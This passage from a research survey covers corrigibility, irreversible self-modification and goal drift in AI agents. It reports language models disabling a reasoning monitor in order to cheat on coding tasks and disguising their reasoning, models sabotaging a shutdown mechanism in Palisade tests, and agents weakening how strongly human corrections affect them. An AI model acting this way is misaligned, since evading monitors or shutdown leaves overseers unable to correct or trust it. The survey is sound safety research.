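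2. For each route, predict how much reward the original goal would yield if the agent refused all updates.
3. Pay the agent that amount as soon as it chooses the route, whether it refuses updates or not, and add a small bonus for accepting them.
4. Make this immediate payment the only thing the agent maximises.

Suppose the predicted rewards are as follows, and the bonus is 0.5.

| Choice | Original goal | Converted goal |
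|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse updates | 10 | 10 |
| Direct route, accept updates | 1 | 10.5 |
| Detour to the button, refuse updates | 8 | 8 |
| Detour to the button, accept updates | 8 | 8.5 |

Under the original goal, the agent takes the direct route and refuses to shut down. If its designers only removed the option to refuse, it would take the detour. Under the converted goal, it takes the direct route and accepts shutdown.

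Hudson proves that the converted agent does as well as the original until the first update request. The converted agent also has no reason to tamper with its goal, because it receives the reward before any tampering could take effect. The proofs assume that the original goal does not include its own preservation, and that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its goal. The predictions must also be accurate, and interfering with the update channel must have some downside for the agent. An extension penalises the agent for creating non-corrigible agents, but it needs a list of the actions that would do so.

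Hudson trained small neural networks on a version of the example with two shutdown tiles, one of which represented the approved channel for updates. Each tile sent a request 90 per cent of the time. In the two layouts where the approved channel was active, the converted agent accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of runs. The alternatives all accepted it in less than 10 per cent of runs, including one that received four times as much reward for shutting down as for reaching the target. An agent that could not refuse requests usually learned to disable the approved channel.

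In a second test, an update would stop a fruit-picking agent from picking unripe fruit. When fruit was plentiful, the acceptance rate was 96 per cent with a large reward for accepting updates and 98 per cent with the conversion. When fruit was scarce, the rates were 74 and 95 per cent. The agent with the large reward also tended to ignore ripe fruit beside it and look for fruit that would trigger an update.

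Hudson also tested three language models on 64 programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt told them to cheat, but warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and stop them if it detected an intention to do so. When the models had a command that disabled the monitor, they used it in 73 per cent of cases. A prompt describing the converted goal reduced this to 1 per cent, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17 per cent to almost zero.

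This is weaker evidence than the gridworld results. The second prompt told the models to act as though they would disable the monitor, but not to disable it, so the experiment shows that they followed an explicit instruction. It doesn't show whether a model trained on converted rewards would acquire a goal with the same property. Hudson suggests testing this next.

### Five utilities in strict order

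*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives an agent five utilities. In descending order of importance, they reward waiting for human approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The agent maximises their weighted sum, with weights far enough apart that success at the task cannot make up for a breach of the others.

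For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and task utility lies between −1 and 1. The score for waiting, which has weight 10, is +1 if the agent waits and −1 if it acts alone, so acting alone loses 20 points. It could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding side effects and 2 for the task, or 19 in total. It can't gain any for the switch, because waiting already leaves the switch working. The agent therefore always waits.

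Nayebi proves that, in a single round, an agent with suitable weights is corrigible even when it and the person see different parts of the situation. If the agent has learned the utilities imperfectly, its chance of failure is at most proportional to the error. Corrigible behaviour can still do harm on average because people may approve bad proposals, so Nayebi's guarantee of benefit assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever its action looks worse than shutdown.

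A second theorem covers many rounds and subagents that inherit the five utilities, but its conditions are very restrictive. Each safety margin must exceed a bound on what the agent could gain in later rounds. With the weights in the required order, this is possible only if the discount factor is below 1/9, so that a point in the next round counts for less than a ninth as much as a point now. The upper limit on the chance of failure also grows more than ninefold with each added round. The theorem therefore has little bearing on agents that plan far ahead, which are the most likely to resist correction. Nayebi supports the design with proofs rather than experiments, and the design depends on accurate measures of truthfulness and side effects.

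Nayebi also proves that no program can always determine, given an arbitrary agent and environment, whether the agent will ever stop being corrigible. For any program P, one can build an agent that does nothing while it runs P and disables its off switch if P finishes. A program that could always determine whether such agents stay corrigible could therefore determine whether any program finishes, which Alan Turing showed to be impossible in 1936. This result does not rule out proofs about a particular design. It matters most when an attacker may have rewritten the agent, so its design is unknown. Nayebi shows that checking such an agent over a fixed number of steps is feasible.

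### Would corrigibility last?

Holtman, Hudson and Nayebi all start with a task and add something that stops the agent from resisting correction. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2024 that designers should instead make corrigibility the agent's only goal. Such an agent would do useful work because its overseers asked for it, and would have no separate task to protect from their corrections.

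Goal preservation would then favour correction. Such an agent would rate a rewrite of itself poorly, by its present goal, if its overseers could no longer find and fix the new version's faults. Paul Christiano argued in 2017 that this might work even if the designers did not get the goal exactly right, because an agent that was corrigible enough would help people find its remaining flaws, making its later versions more corrigible.

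Whether an agent's goal leads it to accept correction depends on the flaw. Suppose an agent wants its overseers to be able to correct it, but underestimates how much time they need to review a change. If they tell it they need more time, its goal gives it a reason to slow down. Suppose instead that training has given it the slightly different goal of making its overseers feel in control. Telling them about the difference would make them feel less in control, so it has a reason to keep quiet, and it will pass the same goal on to its successors.

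*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, a post that reproduces arguments from MIRI, argues that training is likely to produce flaws of this second kind. Behaviour that looks corrigible in training may come from a rough substitute for corrigibility that fails once the AI becomes more capable. The post also argues that corrigibility conflicts with intelligence. Solving hard problems means finding unexpected ways round obstacles, and a programmer's safeguards are obstacles too. The habits of thought that make the AI useful would therefore also work against any exception for safeguards. For this reason, MIRI considers corrigibility "anti-natural" and unlikely to last as an AI becomes superintelligent.

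Several readers disputed this in the comments. One objected to the assumption that capable minds behave like utility maximisers, since people, animals, companies and language models do not. If future AIs don't either, proofs about maximisers may have little bearing on how they will treat correction. Another reader, writing about the models of 2025, thought that MIRI counted apparent resistance to correction as support for its theory but dismissed evidence against it. For instance, some language models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests by Palisade Research, and a later investigation attributed this mainly to confusion about their instructions. A Palisade researcher answered that confusion could not fully explain the sabotage, because some models continued it even when the instructions explicitly gave shutdown priority.

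The objection about utility maximisers weakens MIRI's claim that corrigibility must break down, but it doesn't show that corrigibility would last. An agent may accept correction because it has no consistent goal to defend, and then become more consistent as it improves itself, as Omohundro expected. It could also become impossible to correct even if it has no motive to resist.

Tests can't easily show whether an AI will accept correction. The MIRI post compares testing an AI before it can resist its developers to making a colleague mock dictator of a town to find out how he would govern a country. He knows the townspeople can still remove him, so his good behaviour there reveals little about what he would do with an army. If an agent modifies itself, even an accurate test result applies only to the version tested.

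## Self-changes that cannot be undone

When a self-modification goes wrong, whether the earlier version can be restored depends on who is trying to restore it and what access and information they have. Suppose a heating controller overwrites its own setting of 20 °C with 15 °C. An occupant who remembers the old number and can reach the dial can reverse the change in seconds. If the dial is behind a locked panel, only the landlord, who has the key, can reverse it, and only if someone kept a record of the old number.

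A change is reversible for a particular person only if that person can restore what mattered about the earlier state with the access, records and tools they have, and without unacceptable expense, effort or harm. For the purposes of correction, a self-modification is irreversible when the system's overseers cannot undo it, even if the system itself could.

### What a saved copy restores

An engineer who kept a copy of a language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can restore them exactly. But a language-model agent also includes prompts, tools, memory and the program that connects them, often called its scaffold. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that writes a script for running tests in isolation and reuses it in later rounds. The script lets the agent check patches that it could not check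 before, with the same model. Restoring the weights would not remove the script. The paper hypothesises that an agent can extend its abilities this way without changing its weights, and describes an experiment to test this, which was not run.

Undoing a change to an agent's scaffold requires a record of its earlier state. If an agent raises a timeout from 30 seconds to 60, the scaffold then holds only the new value, so whoever undoes the edit needs to know that the old value was 30. If the edit added a setting, they need to know that the setting did not exist before. In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) had a language model write edits to an agent's scaffold for 600 tasks, along with a procedure for undoing each edit. The edit improved the agent in 478 cases. In 197 of those, or 41 per cent, the undo procedure did not reliably restore the scaffold's earlier state when they tested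 it from a range of starting points.

Many of these failures depended on which undo commands were available. With a first set of commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and routing, an algorithm that had full information could build a working undo procedure for only 48 of the 197 edits. When Sah and colleagues added commands for files, network connections and a few other components, the number rose to 191. The edits were the same in both cases, so 143 of them were irreversible only under the first set of commands.

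Where an engineer can save a snapshot of the affected parts, restoring it works better than using a written undo procedure. In a test of undoing one edit while keeping others, snapshots succeeded in 300 of 300 cases when the other edits affected different parts, and written procedures succeeded in 243. When the other edits affected the same parts, snapshots succeeded in 159 of 300 cases and written procedures in 131.

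Sah and colleagues modeled only the scaffold, but changes outside it are the hardest to undo. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) distinguish an agent's context, which an operator can always cut back to an earlier point, from the agent's effects on the world. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, and deleting a newly created file undoes its creation. After sending a mistaken email, an agent can only send a correction. Zhai and colleagues class an action as irreversible if it has no remedy or if the remedy is too burdensome, as with a settled payment or the deletion of unique data. Better planning afterward does not help with such actions.

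Restoring one installation also does not change other copies. If an agent has copied its new weights to ten other computers, all ten copies keep running after an engineer restores the original machine. The restoration also does not change models trained on the agent's outputs.

*Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing rollback procedures in advance. Besides the old configuration, a rollback may need old tool versions, routing settings and a way to convert the agent's memory back to its earlier format. Before switching on an update, designers should also identify any side effects they cannot reverse. Few systems are this well prepared. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found any rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works. That count includes mechanisms that only revert a stored fact, and fewer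 still can undo an effect on the outside world.

Even a complete backup helps only if people know that something has gone wrong and roughly when, and some self-changes give them little reason to check.

### Becoming uncorrectable without resisting

The agents in the previous section resist correction because their goals give them a reason to. Wang and colleagues describe a failure, structural incorrigibility, that can occur without such a motive. After enough self-modification, the system still receives people's corrections and runs its update procedure, but the corrections no longer change it much.

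An agent can make an irreversible change to itself by changing what it can represent. Suppose an assistant simplifies its internal model to work faster on a narrow task, and can no longer distinguish data that people agreed to share from data they did not. If its overseers later tell it to respect consent, it can memorise the cases they mention, but it can't apply the rule to new ones.

A system can also change how strongly it responds to feedback, as the learner described earlier did by editing its own update rule. Suppose each self-edit halves the weight of human correction. After ten edits, the weight is 1/2¹⁰ = 1/1,024 of its original value, so people would have to repeat a correction about a thousand times to get its original effect. If they give one correction before the first edit and one after each edit, all the later corrections together have less effect than the first, because 1/2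 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … stays below 1 however many edits there are.

This can happen even if the agent does not know that it has overseers. Suppose the agent keeps any edit that raises its task score, and that corrections pull it away from the highest-scoring behaviour. An edit that weakens the corrections will then raise the score, so the agent will keep it. For much the same reason, Ashby's homeostat would have kept a switch position that disabled its own trigger.

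Finally, an agent can change which edits it accepts. Once it gives little weight to correction, an edit that restored that weight would probably lower its task score. If the agent accepts only edits that raise the score, it will reject that edit, and the earlier changes become permanent unless someone can override the rule.

In the halving example, overseers who kept a copy from before the first edit can restore it, but they lose any other improvements the ten edits made. Overseers who can only give feedback have no practical way to undo the edits.

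Since ordinary tests of behaviour may miss the problem, Wang and colleagues propose giving the system a fixed batch of corrections and measuring how much its behaviour changes. They would also reject any edit that takes this response below a minimum. The minimum has to be absolute, because a rule that each edit must preserve at least half of the previous version's response would allow all ten halvings. A rule that the response must stay above 80 per cent of the original would stop the first.

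In a small, illustrative synthetic study, two learners from the same model family trained on the same classification task. One stopped when the sum of its training step sizes reached 2.40, while the other continued to 5.76. Their accuracy was almost identical, both on new data of the same kind (0.917 and 0.915) and on data from a different distribution (0.369 and 0.370). But the difference between test loss and training loss, a sign of overfitting, was 0.030 for the first learner and 0.058 for the second.

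The researchers then gave the same limited correction to the learner that had stopped, to the other learner just after it passed the limit, and to that learner again at the end of its training. They measured the improvement on correction data they had held back.

| Learner | Accuracy after correction | Gain from correction | Gain per unit of parameter change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped at the limit | 0.6294 | 0.0050 | 0.0796 |
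| Just past the limit | 0.6270 | 0.0047 | 0.0748 |
| End of longer training | 0.6199 | 0.0044 | 0.0610 |

The gain falls by about 12 per cent from the first row to the last, and the gain per unit of change falls by 23 per cent. This is weak evidence, because the gains are at most half a percentage point and the difference of 0.0006 between them is much smaller than the reported spread of 0.003 to 0.004 around each one. Neither learner modified itself, since the experimenters decided how long each would train. Wang and colleagues call the study a toy illustration and do not claim that it validates the idea for large systems.

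### Loss of plasticity

There is much more evidence that neural networks can lose the ability to learn even when nothing edits their learning rule. Researchers call this "loss of plasticity", where "plasticity" means the ability to learn from further training, not the measure in bits described earlier.

Psychologists first reported the effect in artificial networks around 2000. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues gave the best-known demonstration in modern networks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (2024). They trained image classifiers on a long series of tasks, each of which involved telling apart two kinds of object, such as cats and houses. The networks reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, which was no harder, they did no better than a simple linear network.

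The same thing happened to a simulated ant-like robot learning to walk. Even when the floor never changed, its performance improved for about 3 million steps and then collapsed. In reinforcement learning, the agent's behaviour affects the data it learns from, so the training data can change even if the environment doesn't.

Dohare and colleagues found that penalising large weights often helped, but their own method, continual backpropagation, worked better. At each step it resets a small fraction of little-used units to random values, and networks trained with it kept learning throughout the experiments.

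Later work found similar losses in language models. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained models of 5 million to 314 million parameters on eight languages in rotation, with 5 billion tokens (pieces of text) of each language at a time. At intervals they copied the model, trained the copy on Vietnamese, measured how efficiently it learned, and discarded it. At first, experience with other languages usually helped. Eventually every model began to learn Vietnamese less efficiently, and the larger ones held out for longer. They estimated that the decline begins after

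T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.8269

blocks of 5 billion tokens, where P is the number of parameters outside the embedding table. For a model with a billion parameters this gives 360 blocks, or 1.8 trillion tokens, and for one with 7 billion it gives about 9 trillion. Seven times as many parameters therefore buy only five times as much training before the decline.

The formula extrapolates far beyond the model sizes tested, but it agrees with separate evidence. According to Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that billion-parameter models responded less well to fine-tuning after more than 2 trillion tokens of initial training, but found no consistent decline at that point in 7-billion-parameter models. The losses in the rotation experiment were small, and differences between languages often hid them. Losses also appeared in three small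 models trained on a constant mixture of the languages, so abrupt task changes cannot be the only cause.

Nobody has found a single internal sign that reliably shows when the decline starts. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measured the size of the weights, the share of nearly inactive units and the behaviour of the attention layers, and each measure failed to track the decline in at least one model. For one partial remedy, they cite *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026), which found that pulling weights more strongly towards zero can keep a model more trainable, although its initial training then goes less well.

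A decline can also be hard to see in test scores. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When RL Fails after SFT*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on worked mathematics solutions. It solved 15.2 per cent of a set of test problems after 2 passes through the data and 15.8 per cent after 32 passes. But when they then trained both versions by reinforcement learning, the version with 32 passes improved much less.

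Researchers restored much of an overtrained model's ability to learn by blending its weights with those of the original model and then resetting the units most responsible for its overconfidence to their original values. The method needs a saved copy of the original model, so someone who has only the overtrained version cannot use it.

Two models can receive the same rewards and still differ in how fast they learn afterwards. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (Schulz, 2026) adapts an experiment from animal psychology in which one animal controls an outcome and its partner receives the same outcome regardless of what it does. Pairs of identical copies of a small language model played a game with two moves. One copy usually earned a reward for a particular pair of moves. The other copy received the same rewards in the same order, whatever it played.

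Both copies then learned a new task, carrying over only their weights. The copy whose rewards had depended on its moves gained about 4 percentage points more expected reward than the other, and was ahead in all eight pairs. On two of the four versions of the new task, it started behind and then overtook the other copy, so a test before this training would have favoured the slower learner. Part of the advantage could have come from practising different moves, so Schulz ran a second experiment in which both copies trained on the same prewritten moves. The copy whose rewards depended on the moves again learned faster.

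The effects are small and were found in a small model. The difference came mostly from control speeding up learning, since copies with no reward training learned about as slowly as the twins. The result matters for correctability because a system's current answers may not show how quickly it will respond to the next round of training.

Developers will probably notice loss of plasticity and have a reason to fix it, because a network that learns everything slowly also stops improving at its own task. Structural incorrigibility may not affect task performance, since the agent that halves only the weight it gives to correction still learns well in every other respect.

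### How much a learner may grow

An agent can also become hard to correct by growing too flexible. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025), in *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents*, study when self-modification preserves a standard guarantee in learning theory that, with enough examples, whatever their source, a learner will probably come close to the best rule in its family. The number of examples needed depends on the family's capacity, which they measure by its VC dimension, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way.

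Suppose an agent classifies points on a line as plus or minus by the sign of a polynomial of degree d. The polynomial can change sign up to d times, so it can match any labelling of d + 1 points. With 20 examples and a degree of 19, the agent can fit the data perfectly even if coin tosses decided the labels, so a perfect fit is no evidence that it will classify the next point correctly. An agent that raises the degree whenever this improves its fit will eventually reach a degree high enough to fit any labelling of a fixed number of examples, although each increase looked like an improvement.

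The same flexibility also makes correction less effective. As Wang et al. (2026) argue, a learner with too much capacity can fit each correction as a special case. The polynomial can bend to fit the corrected point while staying almost the same everywhere else.

The main theorem in the 2025 paper is that the learning guarantee still holds if and only if all the rules the agent could reach, taken together, have a finite VC dimension. Limiting the VC dimension of each version separately is not enough. If every version contains a single rule, each has a VC dimension of zero, but an agent that can move among all possible rules can still match any labels.

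Wang and colleagues propose a two-gate rule to enforce the limit. An agent may adopt an edit only if both of these hold:

- **Validation:** the error on held-out examples falls by at least 2ε + τ.
- **Capacity:** the new rules stay inside a family that the designers fixed beforehand, with a VC dimension no greater than a cap K.

Here ε is the largest likely gap between measured error and true error for any rule in the family, and τ is the improvement the designers require. The old and new measurements could each be wrong by ε in opposite directions, so measured error must fall by at least 2ε + τ. If ε is 0.03 and τ is 0.02, an agent with a measured error of 0.30 may adopt an edit only if the new measured error is 0.22 or lower.

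With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the true error starts at 0.30, the best rule in the family has an error of 0.10, and τ is 0.02, the agent can make at most 0.20/0.02 = 10 edits. Designers can allow more capacity if they have more data, because ε shrinks roughly as the inverse square root of the number of held-out examples.

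The theorem assumes that all examples come independently from one unchanging source. This assumption often fails when an agent changes its surroundings or when overseers choose their corrections after seeing what it does. The limit also concerns a worst-case guarantee. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that large neural networks often learn well even when such guarantees are uninformative, so an agent that exceeds the cap may still be able to learn.

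The rule has a more serious gap when it comes to correction. An edit that halves the weight of human feedback adds no capacity, so it passes both gates if it improves task performance enough. The 2026 paper therefore also requires that an edit preserve the system's response to correction.

### Checking whether an edit is an improvement

The two-gate rule replaces the question of whether an edit is really better with a test that a computer can run on a sample. Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorem makes some such replacement unavoidable.

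No checker can always finish, approve every real improvement and reject every other change. Suppose one could, and suppose the present agent scores 0 on some task. Someone could then write a replacement that contains its own description, runs the checker on itself, and fails the task if approved but succeeds if rejected. The checker would therefore either approve a replacement that is no better or reject a real improvement.

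The theorem also rules out a search that only has to find some improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, because the same argument applies to the list. It still holds if the checker tosses coins and may err up to a third of the time, because an ordinary program could work through every possible sequence of tosses and take the more likely verdict. Keeping the checker secret makes the bad case harder to write, but the case still exists. The theorem does not apply to a checker that consults a person, since a person isn't a program in the required sense, but it doesn't guarantee that the person will be right.

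Checking becomes possible again if the checker runs a fixed number of proposals for a fixed time each. It can then find an improvement whenever one is present, as measured within those limits. The self-referring replacement now fails the test because running the checker takes longer than the time allowed.

Because of these limits, repeated edits can each pass the check and still reduce the number of tasks an agent can solve, even without any trickery. In an example adapted from the paper, an agent can solve ten tasks, but each takes longer than the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each edit makes one task fast and breaks another. After five edits, the agent solves five tasks quickly and cannot solve the other five. Every edit passed the check and the measured score rose from 0 to 5, but the number of tasks the agent can solve, given enough time, fell from ten to five.

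Moser and colleagues suggest periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger limit, which would reveal the loss. By then the agent may have gone through several more versions, so the developers can recover the lost abilities only if they kept the earlier ones.

### Locked, layered and revisable safeguards

A checker protects an agent's goal only if the agent can't edit the checker. Wang and colleagues make this a condition of the two-gate guarantee, because an agent that keeps whatever raises its score would also keep an edit that loosens a gate. They consider adding another gate to guard the first, but the new gate needs protection too. The chain of gates has to end in something the agent can't change, or in a rule that every later version must also obey.

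This is the argument for making some changes impossible for the system to undo. A safeguard in read-only hardware survives a bad self-edit, a slow drift and an attacker who has gained the agent's permissions. But a lock also preserves mistakes, as with the thermostat sealed at 35 °C. A correct rule can become wrong when circumstances change, as when an office kept at 20 °C becomes a wine cellar, which needs to be cooler.

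At the other extreme, a system may be able to revise every part of itself, like the Gödel machine. Such a system can change what its designers got wrong, but also what they got right. If each self-edit has a small chance of corrupting a safeguard, the risk adds up over many edits, as the risk to the chess agent's goal did over repeated upgrades.

A layered design lets the agent change some parts of itself and lets only people change others. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (Yang, 2026) proposes one. It rates revising an answer as low risk, learning a skill as moderate, and changing the procedure that produces further improvements as high or very high. The agent may propose changes, but it cannot edit the evaluator, permissions, audit log or shutdown mechanism, which run under a separate administrator. The system refuses an action if a permission has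 expired or the audit record is incomplete. The design is a company's proposal and has not been implemented, so there is no evidence yet of how well the separation would hold.

In a layered design, the agent cannot undo the safeguard, but its overseers can. Whether this is better than a full lock depends on how well the overseers revise it. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that the designers wrote a rule wrongly, and that overseers would find and repair half of such errors, reducing the chance to 2.5 per cent. But overseers can also spoil a good rule, by mistake or because the agent has misled them. If the chance of their spoiling a good rule is above about 2.6 per cent, the rule is more likely to end up wrong than under a full lock.

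These numbers are invented, but they show what the choice depends on. Locks suit rules that are simple, easy to check in advance and unlikely to become outdated, such as a limit on how much electricity a machine may draw. They suit goals poorly because designers are much less likely to specify goals correctly the first time. A layered design seems best for most safeguards, provided overseers can reliably see what the agent has changed. If Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues are right about scaffolds, overseers need to watch the tools and prompts as well as the weights.

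Wang and colleagues suggest keeping the system open to correction by making its uncertainty about what people want a part that it cannot modify. This would protect the means of correcting other errors without making the goal permanent. The designers would still have to decide whose corrections count and how the system should recognise them, and that decision would be locked in even if it turned out to be wrong.

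## What happens to goals when language-model agents change

A language-model agent changes even when nobody edits it. Every message it receives and every action it takes adds to its context, the text the model reads before choosing its next action. Some agents can also rewrite their own instructions, store lessons in memory, build tools for later use or retrain their weights. Since 2025, researchers have tested each kind of change, mostly by giving an agent a goal or a rule and checking whether the agent still follows it later.

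When an agent fails a check, it is often unclear whether the agent has stopped pursuing the goal or is still pursuing it but doing so badly.

### Drift within one long task

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four language models in charge of a simulated investment fund: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. The weights and the written instructions stayed the same during each run, so only the growing context could change an agent's behaviour. The instructions assigned one goal, either to maximise profit or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. The researchers chose shares so that buying for one goal always worked against the other.

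In the first test, news articles and emails pushed the agent towards the other goal over 30 simulated quarters, but never directly told it to change. An agent with the emissions goal might read about more profitable competitors, or receive an email saying that a pension fund needed better returns. Appeals to the agent's helpfulness worked better than blunt demands.

The drift score compares an agent under pressure with the same agent under no pressure. If the agent puts 80 per cent of its budget into the right shares without pressure and 60 per cent with it, the score is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. When the instructions merely stated the goal, all four models drifted, with scores from 0.25 to 0.37 for the emissions goal and from 0.51 to 0.93 for the profit goal. The two more capable models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, drifted furthest from the profit goal.

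Reminding the agent that this was its only goal removed nearly all of the drift. This suggests that the high scores reflected a guess about what the fund's owners wanted more than a lost goal. An agent that treats a stream of emails from stakeholders as evidence of what they want is not obviously malfunctioning.

The second test is harder to explain this way. The instructions, which now included the reminder, told the agent to maximise profit only until the fund reached a certain size, and then to minimise emissions and sell its high-emission shares. The researchers were looking for early signs of *intrinsification*, in which an agent adopts a means as a permanent goal.

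The longer the temporary phase lasted, the more the agents drifted afterwards. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought the right shares in all 240 runs, even when the temporary phase lasted 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In the hardest conditions, though, it did not sell quite all of the old shares, and the other models also did worse at selling old shares than at buying new ones. When the researchers asked the agents at the end what their goal was, GPT-4o mini usually named profit or a mixture of the two goals, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave either answer.

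Arike and colleagues looked for the cause of the drift by replacing the whole temporary phase with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the original instructions was probably not the main cause. They then restored the incoming messages but replaced the agent's own past replies with random strings. Drift scores rose with the number of such replies, which suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour.

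This second result is weaker than it looks. An agent that copies random strings cannot use its trading tools, and the scoring rule counts that as maximum drift, so a high score may mean only that the agent has stopped working. Also, most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

### Drift taken over from another agent

If agents copy the behaviour in their context, a record of bad behaviour should affect even an agent that did not produce it. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the same trading simulation with models released in 2025. With the profit goal and 30 quarters of pressure, the newer models showed almost no drift, while GPT-4o mini still drifted.

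Each newer model then took over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted for 30 quarters, with instructions that still called for profit. Over the next ten quarters, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally moved further from the goal. The versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reason before they answer usually identified the right goal but struggled to return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

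Some of this may be poor execution. In a version with a 32-quarter temporary phase, most models put each new budget into the right shares but kept the wrong ones they had inherited, and only GPT-5.1 consistently corrected the whole portfolio. Unclear instructions also contributed, as GPT-5-mini did not recover fully until the instructions stated explicitly that its budget included the shares it already held. The takeover test under pressure used a single GPT-4o mini run, chosen because it had drifted, so the test does not show how often agents would inherit such a record in practice.

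In another experiment, an agent pursued profit for 15 quarters, and then the researchers rewrote its original instructions to call for lower emissions, without sending a message about the change. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, as did the reasoning version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. Editing an agent's instructions could therefore fail to correct it, which would be a failure of what Wang and colleagues call teachability. Clearing the old context should help, since these models followed the written goal when they started afresh.

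Models that obey their standing instructions over a user's message do not necessarily resist drift. Menon and colleagues gave models standing instructions to pursue profit, then a user message asking for lower emissions. Qwen3-235B followed the standing instructions more often than any other model outside the GPT family, but it was also among the most likely to inherit drift. The Gemini models usually followed the user, although they had switched goals reliably in the previous experiment.

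The effect of an inherited record was weaker in a simulated emergency department, where the agent had to place insured patients ahead of uninsured ones under pressure to treat the sickest first. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after a period of pressure, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift. The researchers suggest that sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they also allow that the models may have preferences about whom to treat. A drift score measures departure from the assigned goal, whatever the merits of that goal, so an agent that treats patients according to need counts as drifting here.

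Menon and colleagues also point out that agents which resist drift may be harder to correct.

### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

In *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, Stroganov (2026) let six models write and revise their own system prompts, the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation. Each run began with an empty prompt. The model could draft a new version, try it in test conversations, and then adopt it, discard it, or declare that no further change was worthwhile. Most runs had a limit of 20 versions.

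The models worked under three directives. One set no goal, one called for a happier version of the model, and one called for a better version, with "better" left for the model to define. Each of the six models had three runs under each directive, for 54 runs in total.

Whether a model stopped depended mostly on which model it was. Both Claude models ended every run themselves, usually within three versions. GPT-4o ended one run in nine. Stroganov extended one of GPT-4o's other runs to 101 versions, and the model still did not stop.

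To see whether the changes were improvements, Stroganov took 76 comparisons from the runs in which the model was asked for a better version. For each, the model answered one of its own test questions under the old prompt and again under the new one. The same model, using the old prompt, then judged the two answers without knowing which was which. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order.

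| Model | Runs it ended itself, out of 9 | Share of drafts it discarded | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9 | 72% | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 68% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 6 | 18% | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 4 | 16% | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Gemini-3 Pro | 2 | 44% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
| GPT-4o | 1 | 4% | 0 | 0 | 20 |

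GPT-4o could not detect a difference from any of its 20 sampled changes. Its 50th prompt was largely its 49th with different adjectives, although the model described the change as a remarkable evolution. Grok-4 once added two words, "health literacy", and called that a genuine step forward. GPT-5.1's changes made its answers worse more often than better, apparently because its prompts kept growing and its answers became wordier and less concrete.

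In 631 notes explaining the models' decisions, Stroganov found no case where a model allowed for the possibility that one test conversation had gone well by luck. The models had no margin for error like the one in the two-gate rule, so they could keep adopting changes that did nothing.

The values stated in the prompts were more stable. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared in most runs of every model, from the first version onwards, and GPT-4o kept this vocabulary across its 101 versions. No prompt expressed a value that favoured deception or seeking power. But the wording changed a lot. In 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped its words for honesty, helpfulness, safety or uncertainty. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut one prompt from 269 words to eight, which left no mention of helpfulness or uncertainty.

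Stroganov measured the content of the prompts but did not test whether the agents acted on it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 may have been just as helpful with its eight-word prompt, since the effects of the training that made it helpful remain in its weights. A model could also give dishonest answers under a prompt that praises honesty. The stability is unsurprising too, because a model with the same fixed weights wrote, tested and judged every version. When Stroganov asked the models about their values without any self-editing, each model he could still test gave answers that resembled its own final prompts more than any other model's.

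The directive to become happier changed what the prompts were about. On average, 99 per cent of the prompts in the "better" runs mentioned the user, compared with 31 per cent in the "happier" runs. Eight of the 18 final "happier" prompts dealt with the model's own state and did not describe a user. If agents acted on such prompts, their purpose would change substantially, but the models made this change because the researcher asked for it.

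These rates are rough because each combination had only three runs. Some models also stopped for outside reasons. For example, Grok-4's runs for a better version reached a limit on context length.

### Lessons that weaken safeguards

Other experiments measured behavior, usually by checking whether an agent still refused harmful requests after it had changed. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, tested changes to memory, workflow, tools and weights. They did not intend any of these changes to make the agent less safe.

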